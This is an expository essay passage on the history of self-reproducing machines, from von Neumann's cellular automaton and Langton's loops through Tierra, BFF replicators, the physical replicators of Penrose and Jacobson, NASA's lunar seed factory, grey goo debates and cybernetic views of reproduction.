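Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine makes exact copies because nothing in its grid disturbs the tape, so its descendants don't evolve. *From Idea to Reality* reports that he planned further models with continuous movement and random events but never worked them out. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny estimated that the machine and its tape would take up about 200,000 cells. Simulating one reproduction would require at least twice as many, far more than computers of the time could handle. Umberto Pesavento published the first implementation, with some simplifications, in 1995, almost 40 years after von Neumann's death.

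### How small can a self-reproducing pattern be?

In 1968 the computer scientist Edgar Codd reduced the number of states from 29 to 8 while keeping the automaton's ability to compute and construct. Each cell has four neighbours, so the rule has to cover only 32,768 combinations.

Christopher Langton, who later organised the first conference on artificial life, made a far bigger reduction in 1984 by giving up universal construction. His loop also uses eight states, but it has only 86 cells and makes a copy in 151 steps. Signals run round a closed track inside a protective sheath, and an arm sticks out at one corner. When a signal reaches the junction, one copy continues round the loop and another travels down the arm. At the tip, the signals make the arm grow or turn left. After enough turns the arm closes into a second loop, with a set of signals already running inside it, and the connection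 breaks. As in von Neumann's design, the machine both follows and copies its instructions. John Byl removed part of the sheath in 1989 and got a loop of 12 cells that copies itself in 25 steps.

If the complexity threshold is the smallest number of parts that can reproduce, these loops lower it from about 200,000 cells to 12, and Burks's spreading cell lowers it to one. But the rules of the grid now do some of the copying. Suppose each cell in a row is either 0 or 1, and at each step becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and otherwise 0. After four steps, any pattern up to eight cells wide will reappear twice, once four cells to the left and once four to the right. This happens even if the pattern is a meaningless string of digits, because the rule does all the copying.

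Langton's loop does more than that, because the signals inside it direct the construction. But it builds only loops, and has no spare tape that could describe an F. Other researchers later attached computing machinery to similar loops. Sayama and Nehaniv call this an inessential addition, because the loops didn't use the machinery to reproduce and it contributed nothing to their evolution. The loops therefore show that reproduction in itself doesn't require a complicated machine. They don't refute the conjecture that a machine must be fairly complicated before its descendants can become more so, because their designers never required them to produce anything except another loop.

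### Why evolution might favour the simpler machine

Von Neumann's design shows that descendants can become more complex, but selection may well favor simpler ones. Suppose that building a D takes 100 hours and building an F takes another 20. Machines that have lost F double in number every 100 hours, while those that keep it double every 120. After 600 hours, one machine without F has become 64, and one with F has become 32. After 6,000 hours, if the parts haven't run out, the simpler machines outnumber the others by about a thousand to one. F will last only if it helps a machine survive or reproduce enough to make up for the extra building time, which a pump can't do where water has no use.

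The experiments below all allowed copies to vary and compete, but they differed in what else a program or pattern could usefully do.

### Barricelli's numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian mathematician, ran the first of these experiments in 1953, on the computer that von Neumann's group had built at Princeton. He worked night shifts when the machine was not running defence calculations. *From Idea to Reality* describes his world as a row of squares, each either empty or holding a small positive or negative whole number.

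In Barricelli's earliest trials, done by hand on graph paper, each number n copied itself n squares away at every step. A 3 produced another 3 three squares away in one direction, and a −3 produced another −3 three squares away in the other. When two numbers landed on the same square, Barricelli put a different number there, which counted as a mutation. The system had reproduction, heritable mutation and competition for space, but it settled into a stable state. He complained that the numbers would never become anything more complex than numbers, however many mutations occurred.

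Barricelli believed that the genes in a cell descend from organisms that were once independent, so he changed the rules to make numbers depend on one another. A number could now reproduce only if a helper number was in a particular place nearby, and the helper determined where the copy went. Groups of numbers that sustained each other then formed spontaneously, and he called them symbioorganisms. Some repaired damage, some exchanged parts with others, and some were parasites. One dominant species followed another over thousands of generations. When Barricelli set successful species against each other, he concluded that evolution had made them better at surviving.

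That is real evolution, though the organisms mainly got better at staying in the row. In 1959 and 1960 Barricelli tried to give them something else to do. When two organisms competed for a square, they played a game called Tac Tix for it, and he interpreted 16 of each organism's numbers as its strategy. In several runs, more of the organisms came to play with some skill. But the results varied from run to run, and in at least one run a parasite evolved and disrupted its host's progress. Because the rules for reading those 16 numbers were fixed, an organism could become a better Tac Tix player but could never take up a different activity. In his last paper on the subject, in 1987, Barricelli, then 75, suggested letting organisms evolve structures such as membranes, with which they could control their surroundings, but he left the programming to others.

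### Tierra and its parasites

The ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra, which he described in 1991, with a program that could already copy itself. He wrote it by hand in a simple machine language and released it into a simulated computer. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, and random mutations altered their instructions. Soon there were parasites, programs that had lost their own copying routine and reproduced by running the one in a neighbouring program's memory. They were shorter than their hosts, so they could copy themselves faster, but they couldn't reproduce without a host nearby. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that forms of symbiosis also evolved.

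Tierra impressed people because Ray hadn't designed any of these relationships. But a parasite is a simpler program than its host, even though a community with both is more complex than one with only hosts. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes Tierra's dynamics as limited but interesting.

The limit may come partly from what mutations can change. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* argues that Tierra's operating system carries out significant parts of reproduction, so the programs don't contain those parts. A mutation can change how a program calls on the operating system, but can't improve the operating system. By contrast, in von Neumann's and Langton's grids, the pattern of cells itself encodes the constructor. The paper also concludes that a good ancestor for lasting evolution would differ somewhat from the programs in Tierra and similar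 systems.

In Avida, a later system of the same kind, a program receives extra running time if it performs certain calculations unrelated to copying. This can offset the burden of F, so evolution can preserve additional machinery, but only for tasks that the experimenter has chosen to reward.

### Evoloops

Langton had hoped that loops like his could evolve, but they were too fragile. Dead loops filled the grid, and any collision was likely to wreck the loops involved. Sayama solved both problems in the 1990s. He first added a state that spreads through a broken loop and dissolves it, which frees space for new ones. He then rewrote the rules so that a loop could often survive a collision, but with altered signals. In 1999 this work produced evoloops, which run on a grid with nine states per cell.

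Collisions between loops produced variation, so nobody had to add random mutations. The program contained no measure of success, but loops that copied themselves quickly and survived collisions left more descendants. The process is deterministic, so the same starting pattern always leads to the same evolutionary history. Sayama and Nehaniv call evoloops the first self-reproducers of von Neumann's kind to evolve by natural selection. One of them designed the system, but the claim follows from their definition, which requires both copying and heritable variation.

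Evoloops evolved towards the smallest workable size, as one would expect, since larger loops mostly reproduce more slowly. When Salzberg and Sayama recorded the instructions inside every loop in their simulations, they found much more diversity than anyone had noticed before, and saw that evolution continued long after the loops had reached their minimum size. This later evolution produced new kinds of small loops but no new abilities.

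### Replicators from random programs

Von Neumann, Ray and Sayama each started with a machine designed by someone. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked whether replicators, programs that copy themselves, would appear if nobody supplied one. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each and treated the strings as programs in a minimal language called BFF, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The instructions move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte, or form a loop.

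In each round, the computer picked pairs of programs at random and joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes. It ran the string, which could overwrite any part of itself, then cut it in half and returned the halves to the pool. No goal or reward guided the process. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other, rather than through luck at the start or random mutation. When they stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs, replicators had taken over in only three. When they planted one hand-written replicator at the start, it took over in 22% of runs of the same length. If replicators that arise by chance do about as well as the planted one, only about 1.4% of random starts can have contained one. Takeovers also occurred at about the usual rate without random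 mutation.

The result depends on the programming language. The researchers also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest replicator they could write in it was 60 bytes long, and a variant of the language allowed one of 25 bytes. Both spread readily when planted, but no replicator arose from random programs in either language, even after billions of executions. The length of the simplest replicator seems to matter a great deal, although the researchers doubted that it was the only factor.

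*Computational Life* also reports rising complexity. Its measure detects mass copying well, but it can jump without any program becoming more complicated than its ancestors. The measure is the information in the byte frequencies alone minus the size of the compressed soup, both in bits per byte. A random soup scores about zero, because its bytes carry 8 bits each and compression can't reduce them. A soup filled with copies of one program whose 64 bytes are all different scores nearly 6, because the frequencies give 6 bits per byte and the compressed size is close to zero.

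Some of the later changes were improvements. In a version that simulated the Z80, a microprocessor, the first replicators copied themselves piece by piece, through a roundabout use of the processor's temporary storage. They were usually replaced by others that used the built-in instructions for copying whole blocks of memory. In another version, which used a language called Forth, the replicators also became better at copying. They kept changing but stayed broadly similar, and some very short ones hardly changed at all. The researchers left open how much complexity such systems can produce, and whether anyone could steer them towards more complex functions.

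Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that included two of the original researchers, returned to the experiment in *BFF* with a test that could recognise a single replicator before it spread. The test ran a program repeatedly alongside random bytes and checked how much of the program survived in the copies. They used it to compare the soup with a much cruder search that generated random programs one after another.

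| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Pairs of programs interact in the soup | 5 million |
| Every byte is equally likely | 29 million |
| Half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| Half the bytes are instructions or the number 64 | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it can place the two pointers one program apart. The fastest search therefore relied on a person knowing this, but using more instructions was enough on its own to beat the soup. Gentler mutation, which changed one byte in 200 at a time, also beat the soup when it used the best mix of bytes, needing 1.9 million programs. With uniformly random bytes, it needed 950 million.

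This undercuts the view that interaction between programs is an especially powerful way to discover replicators. Replicators still need interaction to spread, since programs that never meet can't overwrite each other. Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators have to grow out of smaller pieces that earlier copying had put together. They cancelled any interaction that combined pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but didn't take over. So even the step from random bytes to a replicator may owe more to chance and a favourable mix of ingredients than to complexity building on itself.

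### Open-ended evolution

Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new forms, and increasingly complex behaviour, without settling on a best design. Sayama and Nehaniv report that one or a few species came to dominate nearly all the evolving systems they reviewed, in cellular automata and similar grids. They know of no general principle that prevents this. A changing environment may help, because the best design keeps changing too, though perhaps not indefinitely. In 2017 Adams and colleagues got unbounded novelty from a row of cells by letting the update rule change with the state of the system, but their patterns did not reproduce, so this was not evolution in von Neumann's sense.

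Selection can also favour complexity, for example when a more complicated brain finds more food. In *How evolution guides complexity*, Yaeger (2009) simulated an ecosystem of agents controlled by small neural networks and measured the complexity of the networks' activity. His results suggest that evolution always influences complexity, but in different directions at different times.

*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) also returns to Barricelli's idea that complex organisms come from partnerships between simpler ones. It finds a close parallel between his symbioorganisms and the BFF replicators, since in both cases self-copying structures arise from local rules without a designer. The parallel concerns how replicators begin. Knierim and colleagues likewise measured how long the first replicator took to appear, and they regard a good computational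 version of the ways living things exchange genes as an open problem.

No one has yet tested whether von Neumann's own machine evolves toward greater complexity. In 2024, Sayama and Nehaniv still listed Darwinian evolution in a population of his universal constructors as an unsolved problem. The machines would first have to survive noise and collisions with one another, and his design doesn't provide for either.

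## Has anyone built a physical machine that reproduces?

Von Neumann gave up on physical machines when he moved to his grid of cells, but other people began building them in 1957, the year he died. Since then inventors have made wooden blocks, model trains and robots that assemble copies of themselves from ready-made parts. Nobody seems to have built a machine that makes a working copy of itself from raw materials, though several people have planned one.

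### Penrose's wooden blocks

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, published the first working design in 1957 with his son Roger, a physicist. He wanted to learn how simple a reproducing thing could be, because the earliest forms of life presumably lacked the machinery of a modern cell. *From Idea to Reality* lists the rules he set himself. The units had to be as simple as possible and of very few kinds. They had to be able to form at least two different reproducing structures, and each structure could form only as a copy of an existing one.

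The simplest version uses two kinds of plywood block, A and B, on a narrow track where they can slide but can't pass each other. Shaking the track from side to side makes the loose blocks bump into one another, but they never join. Someone then adds a seed, an A and a B already hooked together at a tilt. When the shaking pushes a loose block against the seed, the seed tips the block so that it can hook onto a neighbour of the other kind. This makes a second pair, which can tip other blocks in turn.

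The blocks can also hook together as BA. A seed of either type produces only pairs of its own type, so a pair passes only one bit of information to its offspring.

Penrose later built a machine that could move about on a flat surface and divide. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the seed is two columns of blocks held together by two hooks. When a loose column joins one side, it releases one hook and sets a catch so that only one more column can join. That column releases the other hook, and the group of four splits in the middle into two pairs, each like the original. His most complicated designs copied chains of any length, in imitation of DNA.

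In Scientific American's *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself* (1959), Penrose wrote that he had done without "prefabricated units such as wheels and photoelectric cells". His machine has no wheels, but every block is a prefabricated unit. Somebody has to cut the hooks and edges to exactly the right shape, and most of the ingenuity is in those shapes. Somebody also has to shake the blocks, which supplies all the energy.

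In 1958 Penrose showed a film of the blocks at a genetics congress in Montreal. The *Montreal Gazette* worried that such work might lead to an artificial replicator that got "out of control", and called the implications "tremendous—and a little terrifying". The blocks themselves were easy to control, since they stopped reproducing when people stopped shaking them or when the loose blocks ran out.

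### Jacobson's model trains

Homer Jacobson of Brooklyn College published a description of his replicator in 1958. He had first imagined a machine that would pick parts out of a junkyard, but he couldn't see how to design a motor that would lift a copy of itself and set it down in exactly the right place. So he built his replicator from a model railway, using parts that could drive themselves.

Two kinds of train car, heads and tails, circulate in random order round a loop of track with several sidings. No new pairs form until someone parks a head and a tail together on a siding. When the parked head detects another head passing, it signals its tail to throw the switch, and the passing car runs onto the next siding. The pair then catches a passing tail in the same way. The two captured cars form a new pair, the old pair turns itself off, and the new one starts filling the siding after that.

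Only the newest pair works at any time, so the number of pairs grows by one at a time rather than doubling. The process ends when the cars or sidings run out, or when something goes wrong. Jacobson called such an error a mutation and remarked that, as in living things, it is "usually fatal" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Modern Prometheus*, 2014).

Freitas and Merkle observe that the process depends heavily on the track, with its spacing system, end stops and motor cutoffs. Each head car also carries the instructions before it joins a pair, so the parent doesn't have to pass on a plan. Jacobson designed, but apparently never built, a version in which the parent does pass on the plan. Only one car carries the plan, on a punched card, and the tails carry blank cards. The parent punches its plan into a blank card, which corresponds to von Neumann's copier duplicating the tape.

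Jacobson acknowledged that his models were simple assemblies of complex parts, whereas living things are complex assemblies of simple parts. He suggested scoring such machines for elegance, with higher scores for simpler parts and simpler surroundings. The blocks would score higher than the trains, and a bacterium living on sugar and salts would score far higher than both.

### Three plans for machines that make their own parts

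The mathematician Edward Moore had already proposed more ambitious machines in *Artificial Living Plants* (Moore, 1956). They would sit on the seashore, take in air, seawater and sand, and use sunlight to turn them into wires, gears and pipes, which they would assemble into more machines like themselves. People would harvest the machines for a material they contained, such as magnesium, much as farmers harvest cotton.

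Moore thought von Neumann had solved the logical problem and that the hard part would be chemistry. He guessed that the design would take five to ten years and cost $50 million to $75 million if engineers could find a few materials that simple processes could make. Otherwise, it might take decades and cost hundreds of millions. Nobody seems to have taken up his proposal.

Moore also advised against giving the plants any power to evolve, at least at first, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". Von Neumann had wanted heritable mutations, but they were of no use to Moore, who wanted a crop to harvest. He foresaw that the plants would need international controls and that ecologists would worry about their competing with real plants for sunlight. Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, suggested in 1972 that people might prefer to have corals and oysters collect minerals from the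 sea, because they would do it more quietly.

In a 1957 lecture in Berlin, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse asked how small a workshop could be and still grow into a complete industrial plant. The workshop would need enough machine tools to make all of its own tools, and he called the smallest such workshop a technical germ-cell. He imagined it making a slightly smaller copy of itself, which would make a still smaller copy, and so on down to microscopic size. Engineers could then plant a germ-cell, supply it with energy and raw materials, and let it grow into a factory. Zuse admitted that different physical principles apply at different sizes, and left that problem to future research. He later designed prototypes for some of the components.

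The most detailed plan came from a 1980 NASA summer study, published as a chapter of *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, roughly as much cargo as four Apollo missions could have delivered. Some robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to pave a floor, and others would dig up soil for a chemical plant that extracted the useful elements. Other machines would make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The seed would cover a disc 120 metres across, use 1.7 megawatts and make 100 tons of its own components in a working year, enough to copy itself once.

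These figures were very rough. The team's subsystem estimates added up to between 63 and 146 tons of mass and between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts of power. The team chose 100 tons and one year partly because they seemed plausible and had come up in earlier discussions.

The study's growth estimate is also easy to misquote. It says output could reach about a million tons a year "in just 10 years", but these are working years. Each takes two calendar years in the study's table, presumably because a solar-powered factory can't run through the lunar night, so the million tons would arrive after 20 calendar years. The estimate also depends on all the factories, eventually thousands of them, sharing the work on each new one perfectly. If N factories share the job, the next takes only 1/N of a year, and after ten working years there are 12,367 of them. With simple doubling, and a first year for setting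 up, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, making 51,200 tons a year.

### Closure

A seed factory has to make everything it consists of. A self-reproducing machine's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that it can supply itself. Penrose's blocks and Jacobson's trains have almost no closure, because they provide only the assembly and part of the control.

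Parts are a problem because the machines that make them also have parts. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind requires, on average, r new kinds for the machinery that makes it. Those new kinds require machinery too, so the total is 1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …). The list never ends if r is 1 or more, but it ends at 10,000 kinds if r is 0.9. Human industry as a whole makes all its own machines, so some finite list exists, but the NASA team said nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

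Getting the materials can be just as hard. The amount of lunar soil the factory must process for each kilogram of machinery equals the fraction of an element in the machine divided by its fraction in the soil, adjusted for losses. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so at the team's assumed 93% efficiency, a machine that is half iron needs about 4 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so a machine that is just 1% copper needs about 750 kg.

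| Assumed composition of the machine | Chemical elements | Soil needed per kg of machine for complete materials closure |
|---|---|---|
| What American industry consumed in 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Non-fuel materials that Americans consumed in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The team's own factory | 18 | 45 kg |

The team reduced this to 45 kg by eliminating the rare elements from the design. In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil was enough for 90% closure, so nearly all the digging is for the last 10%. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to ship in the remaining 5 to 10%, which engineers call "vitamin parts". These are typically computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but very hard to make.

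Freitas and Merkle explain that the team nonetheless aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, with a chip-making plant of about 7 tons, but didn't insist on full closure of information. People on Earth could run the robots by remote control, in which case the factory would need human help to produce a second factory.

Engineers are still planning this factory. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes a 10-tonne seed that would grow to 100 tonnes before making its first copy.

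### What people have built since

The later machines handle their parts much better than the trains did, and still make hardly any of them.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked with parts that arrive in random order, as they do in von Neumann's lake. *Machines making other machines* (2005) describes small robotic blocks that use motorised hooks to link into a chain in a particular order. A block attached to the wrong kind of neighbour lets go, so the chain can correct mistakes as it copies itself. The blocks can't make a hook, a motor or a chip. The article calls physical replicators of any sort "delicate and rare".

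*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005), published the same year, described a robot made of cubes about 10 cm wide. Each cube is cut along a diagonal so that one half can swivel against the other, and electromagnets hold neighbouring cubes together. In about two and a half minutes, a tower of four cubes bends over, picks up new cubes and stacks them into a second tower. People have to keep putting cubes at the pick-up points, and each cube already contains its own motor and processor. The Engineer noted that a robot built this way could also repair itself by replacing a faulty cube, which von Neumann's design could not do.

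By contrast, RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer started developing in Britain in 2005, makes parts but doesn't assemble them. It prints the plastic pieces of another RepRap, which are about half of its parts, not counting nuts and bolts. The owner buys the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembles the new printer by hand. Bowyer and his colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 of the machines after two and a half years, which is impressive, although people who wanted printers did much of the work of reproducing them.

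Xenobots are small clumps of living frog cells. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that when they put the clumps in a dish with loose frog cells, the clumps swam around and pushed the loose cells into piles. Over about five days, the larger piles developed into new clumps that could swim. The process usually died out quickly. Using a computer search, the team found that C-shaped parents could keep it going for four generations, but the offspring were ordinary balls that didn't inherit the useful shape. Xenobots also can't make cells, so they depend on a person to supply them, just as Jacobson's trains depended on a supply of cars.

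In 2025 a group at Columbia University that included Philippe Wyder and Hod Lipson described robots built from magnetic bars that can lengthen and shorten. The robots grow by picking up more bars, which the group calls robot metabolism. One of them, a tetrahedron, added a bar that it used as a walking stick, and went downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots can grow and make modest improvements to themselves, but this isn't reproduction, because they can't make the bars and adding one enlarges a robot rather than producing another.

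Some machines assemble themselves from finished modules, and another prints some of its own parts. Combining these abilities is difficult because a printer that also assembled its copies would need arms, which it would also have to make.

### Grey goo

The fear that the *Montreal Gazette* expressed in 1958 came back with nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined assemblers, molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers, by putting atoms in place. He supposed that one could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

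After n doublings there are 2ⁿ assemblers. Ten hours allows 36 doublings, which produce more than 68 billion assemblers. If each weighs a trillionth of a gram, together they weigh about 0.07 grams, and nobody would notice them. After 17 hours they weigh more than a tonne, and after 37 hours they outweigh the Earth. Nearly all the growth happens at the end, so someone who waits until the assemblers are visible has already lost much of the time available to stop them.

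Drexler knew the chemicals would run out long before then. He warned instead that engineers might build replicators tougher and more efficient than natural organisms, and that these might spread like pollen and destroy the living world within days. This became known as the grey goo problem.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in his 2000 *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines share a danger that nuclear weapons lack, because they could make copies of themselves. A small group or a single accident might therefore do unlimited damage. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

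Chris Phoenix and Drexler replied in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that manufacturing does not require free-living replicators. They described a factory of tiny machines fixed in place inside a box, which receives purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside. Such a factory could make the parts for another, so production could double repeatedly, but none of its machines could leave the box and live on plants. Phoenix and Drexler thought a dangerous replicator would be very difficult to build and that people would have little reason to try. They still wanted such devices banned, but considered weapons made by ordinary nanofactories a more urgent problem.

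This is a good answer to the fear of an accident. Grey goo would have to move about, find its own food and digest it, and a factory that has none of these abilities is unlikely to acquire all of them through a fault. It's a weaker answer to Joy's small group with bad intentions, who would design those abilities on purpose. It also doesn't apply to Moore's plants or the lunar factory, which are designed to live off natural resources. Since nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, both sides had to guess its properties.

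### What limits growth

Limited energy would slow a replicator down well before it outweighed the Earth. Moore pointed out that the energy needed to build a machine rises with its mass, while the sunlight it can collect rises only with its area. A machine twice as large in every dimension needs eight times the energy but collects only four times the sunlight, so it takes twice as long to reproduce. This is why a film of algae can double in less than a week, while a giant sequoia may take centuries.

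The same reasoning applies to Drexler's assemblers if they run on sunlight. Suppose they capture an average of 40 watts per square metre and need 20 megajoules to build each kilogram, about the energy released by burning a kilogram of dry wood. They could double every 1,000 seconds only until they reached 2 grams per square metre. At a kilogram per square metre, doubling would take almost six days.

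Assemblers that ate plants would have a richer supply of energy, but they would give off heat. Freitas calculated in 2000 that if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would take about 20 months to consume all living things. If they worked faster, they would be hotter and easier to detect, which would give people a chance to respond.

Materials and space run out too. About three billion of NASA's seed factories would cover the Moon, and if their number kept doubling, they would reach that total within 33 working years. Long before that, factories in the middle of a cluster would have used up the soil around them. If they couldn't bring in more from the edges, only the outermost factories could go on reproducing, and growth would no longer be exponential.

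Incomplete closure has a similar effect. With 96% closure, each new 100-ton factory needs 4 tons of vitamin parts from Earth. Going from one factory to 512 would take 2,044 tons. The shipments would have to double every working year along with the factories, so the system could grow only as fast as its supply from Earth. A computer worm largely escapes this limit because it spreads to computers that people have already built.

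A designer can leave out part of the closure on purpose. In what Freitas and Merkle call a broadcast architecture, the replicating units carry no blueprint and follow instructions that someone transmits to them, so they stop reproducing if the transmission stops.

A population of machines keeps growing despite copying errors as long as each machine makes, on average, more than one working successor before it breaks down. If a tenth of the copies don't work, the number of working machines can still double, but slightly later.

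Copying errors matter more for safety. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022), the engineer Alex Ellery considers how to prevent runaway growth among machines sent to the Moon or the stars. According to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe, we Should Figure*, his biologically inspired controls would limit how many times the machines can replicate. With a limit of ten rounds, one machine could become at most 1,024. But a copying error might disable the counter, and the faulty machine's descendants would keep reproducing after the others had stopped. This risk is a better reason for Moore's advice against mutation than the one he gave.

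## How does producing oneself differ from copying oneself?

Penrose's blocks needed somebody to shake them, and Jacobson's trains needed a track that did much of the work. Some of the examples of reproduction that several cyberneticians wrote about in the early 1960s needed even more help. These examples make it hard to say how much of the work a thing must do before it counts as reproducing itself.

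### Wiener's imitating circuit

In 1961 Wiener added a chapter on learning and self-reproducing machines to the second edition of *Cybernetics*. He thought von Neumann had already settled whether a machine could be complicated enough to reproduce itself. He wanted a procedure for doing it, at least for one broad class of machines, and he required that the replica be able to perform the same functions as the original.

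Wiener chose to work with transducers, devices such as amplifiers that turn one varying signal into another, so that the output at any moment depends on the past of the input. He began with what he called a black box, a transducer that does something definite to its input even though we may know nothing about its insides. He then added a white box, whose workings the builder does know. He wanted to make the white box behave like the black box without opening the black box.

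The white box contains many fixed transducers, G₁, G₂ and so on. Each has an adjustable weight, and the box adds up their weighted outputs. With enough of them, some choice of weights will closely match the black box's output, T:

T(t) ≈ w₁G₁(t) + w₂G₂(t) + …

To find the weights, one feeds the same random electrical noise into both boxes. Wiener chose the fixed transducers so that, with noise as the input, the product of any two different outputs averages 0 over time, and the square of any one output averages 1. Multiplying the black box's output by G₁ and taking the average therefore eliminates every term except the first, leaving w₁. Suppose the black box produces 3G₁ − 2G₂. Its output times G₁ averages 3 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 3, the correct weight. Doing the same with G₂ gives −2.

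Noise works well because, given enough time, it will resemble any signal, so the white box learns how the black box responds to all of them. As *Cybernetic artificial intelligence* (Liu, 2023) explains, a bank of filters condenses the signal's past into a list of numbers, and each G is a fixed polynomial in those numbers. With ten numbers and polynomials up to the third degree, there are 286 weights to find.

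The circuit also has to multiply voltages, which was difficult at the time. One method uses a component that squares its input, since xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]. Dennis Gabor, a physicist in London, claimed that his new multiplier worked at up to about 1,000 cycles a second, and Wiener was still waiting to hear how accurate it was. Liu expects that the whole machine, if built, would have had the usual problems of analog computers, such as accumulating errors.

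The circuit in Wiener's design sets the weights without human intervention, turning the white box into a likeness of the black box. He asked whether this was philosophically very different from a gene acting as a template for copies of itself, or a virus making more virus from its host's tissues.

The circuit differs from a machine that produces itself because, as *From Idea to Reality* points out, the behaviour it reproduces plays no active part in its own reproduction. The black box only responds to noise. The multipliers, the averaging circuits and the devices that adjust the weights all belong to the apparatus around it. If the black box is an amplifier, the white box becomes an amplifier too, but it can't turn a third box into anything.

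Liu considers a more favourable case, in which the black box is one of Wiener's imitating machines, with random weights. A second machine that imitates its behaviour ends up with the same weights. But only the weights are copied, and somebody has to build both machines beforehand. Genes don't copy themselves either, since enzymes copy them. A cell's genes, however, include instructions for making those enzymes, whereas a list of weights contains no instructions for making a multiplier.

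### A yawn and its surroundings

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and leading cybernetician, argued in *The Self-Reproducing System* (1962) that reproduction is a property of a form and its environment together. One of his examples was a yawn. People who see somebody yawn tend to yawn themselves, so a yawn can reproduce in a roomful of people, even though they supply nearly all the machinery for making the next one. A yawn can't reproduce if nobody else is in the room, just as a bacterium can't reproduce on dry glass.

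Ashby therefore thought that the special properties of the Earth's environment made biological reproduction more interesting than yawning. The index of his notebooks at ashby.info has an entry under 1960 that reads "self reproduction, impossible", presumably because nothing reproduces without an environment. According to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, he similarly argued in another 1962 paper that there is really no such thing as self-organization.

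He had applied the idea to the origin of life in his 1956 textbook, in a passage that *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems* reproduces. If a form's presence in one place makes it more likely to appear elsewhere, a world without that form is unstable. The lifeless Earth was almost in equilibrium, but some combinations of carbon and nitrogen reproduce, so a single one was enough to start a process that led further and further from lifelessness.

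Ashby's definition is too broad to explain evolution. If someone yawns with an odd whistle, the people who catch the yawn will probably yawn in their own usual way, so the whistle doesn't pass on. *From Idea to Reality* likewise objects that many of his examples lack the heritable mutations that von Neumann required.

Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician who built machines that learned, was more interested in how a machine's surroundings could keep evolution going. A designer can reward machines for making progress, but has to decide in advance what counts as progress. In *An Approach to Cybernetics* (1961), Pask pointed out that if other evolving machines make up more and more of a machine's environment, every change in one of them gives the rest a new problem. The designer then doesn't have to build a drive to evolve into the rewards. The parasites in Tierra later created new problems for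 their hosts in this way. Pask also expected successful machines to develop a hierarchy of languages to encode their own design and their relations with the environment.

In the Soviet Union, critics had attacked cybernetics in the early 1950s as a "reactionary pseudoscience", but by 1959 the Academy of Sciences had set up a council for it. In 1961 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave a well-attended seminar at Moscow State University called "Automata and Life". He began with three questions:

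1. Can machines reproduce, and can they evolve in the process into machines more perfect than the originals?
2. Can machines experience emotions?
3. Can machines have desires, and set themselves new problems that their builders did not give them?

Kolmogorov answered that a materialist has no fundamental reason to say no to any of these questions. If organisms are made of matter and can do such things, machines should in principle be able to do them too. But he expected progress to be slower than many people thought. Researchers were studying only the simplest conditioned reflexes and formal logic, and nothing in the vast space between them. Some had programmed computers to compose music, for instance, but he thought they would first have to understand how a being that needs music differs from one that doesn't.

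One can compare all these cases by how much of the work of reproduction the thing itself does and how much its surroundings do.

| What reproduces | What it does itself | What its surroundings supply |
|---|---|---|
| A yawn | Sets off the next yawn | People with the nerves and muscles for yawning |
| Wiener's black box | Responds to noise | The noise, a second machine, and the circuits that compare and adjust |
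| A virus | Carries genes that redirect a cell | The cell's ribosomes, energy and raw materials |
| Von Neumann's machine | Builds the offspring, copies the description tape and controls the process | Finished parts and energy |
| A bacterium | Does all that, and makes its own large molecules | Food, water and tolerable conditions |

This is a matter of degree, and even the bacterium depends on its surroundings. It also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Most of the work happens inside the system if it is the virus together with the cell it has infected, but almost none does if it is a single lathe in Zuse's self-reproducing workshop. An observer has to choose the boundary in these cases, whereas Maturana and Varela's theory concerns systems that make their own boundaries.

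### Autopoiesis, clause by clause

Maturana and Varela developed their definition in Chile in the early 1970s to explain how a single organism stays alive, whether or not it ever reproduces. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* describes this as a view of life "in time", in contrast to the evolutionary view of life across generations. It acknowledges that the evolutionary view dominates research on the origin of life.

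Slightly simplified, the definition is that an autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce components. As these components interact, they continually regenerate the network that produced them. They also make the machine a distinct unit in space by setting the limits within which the network operates.

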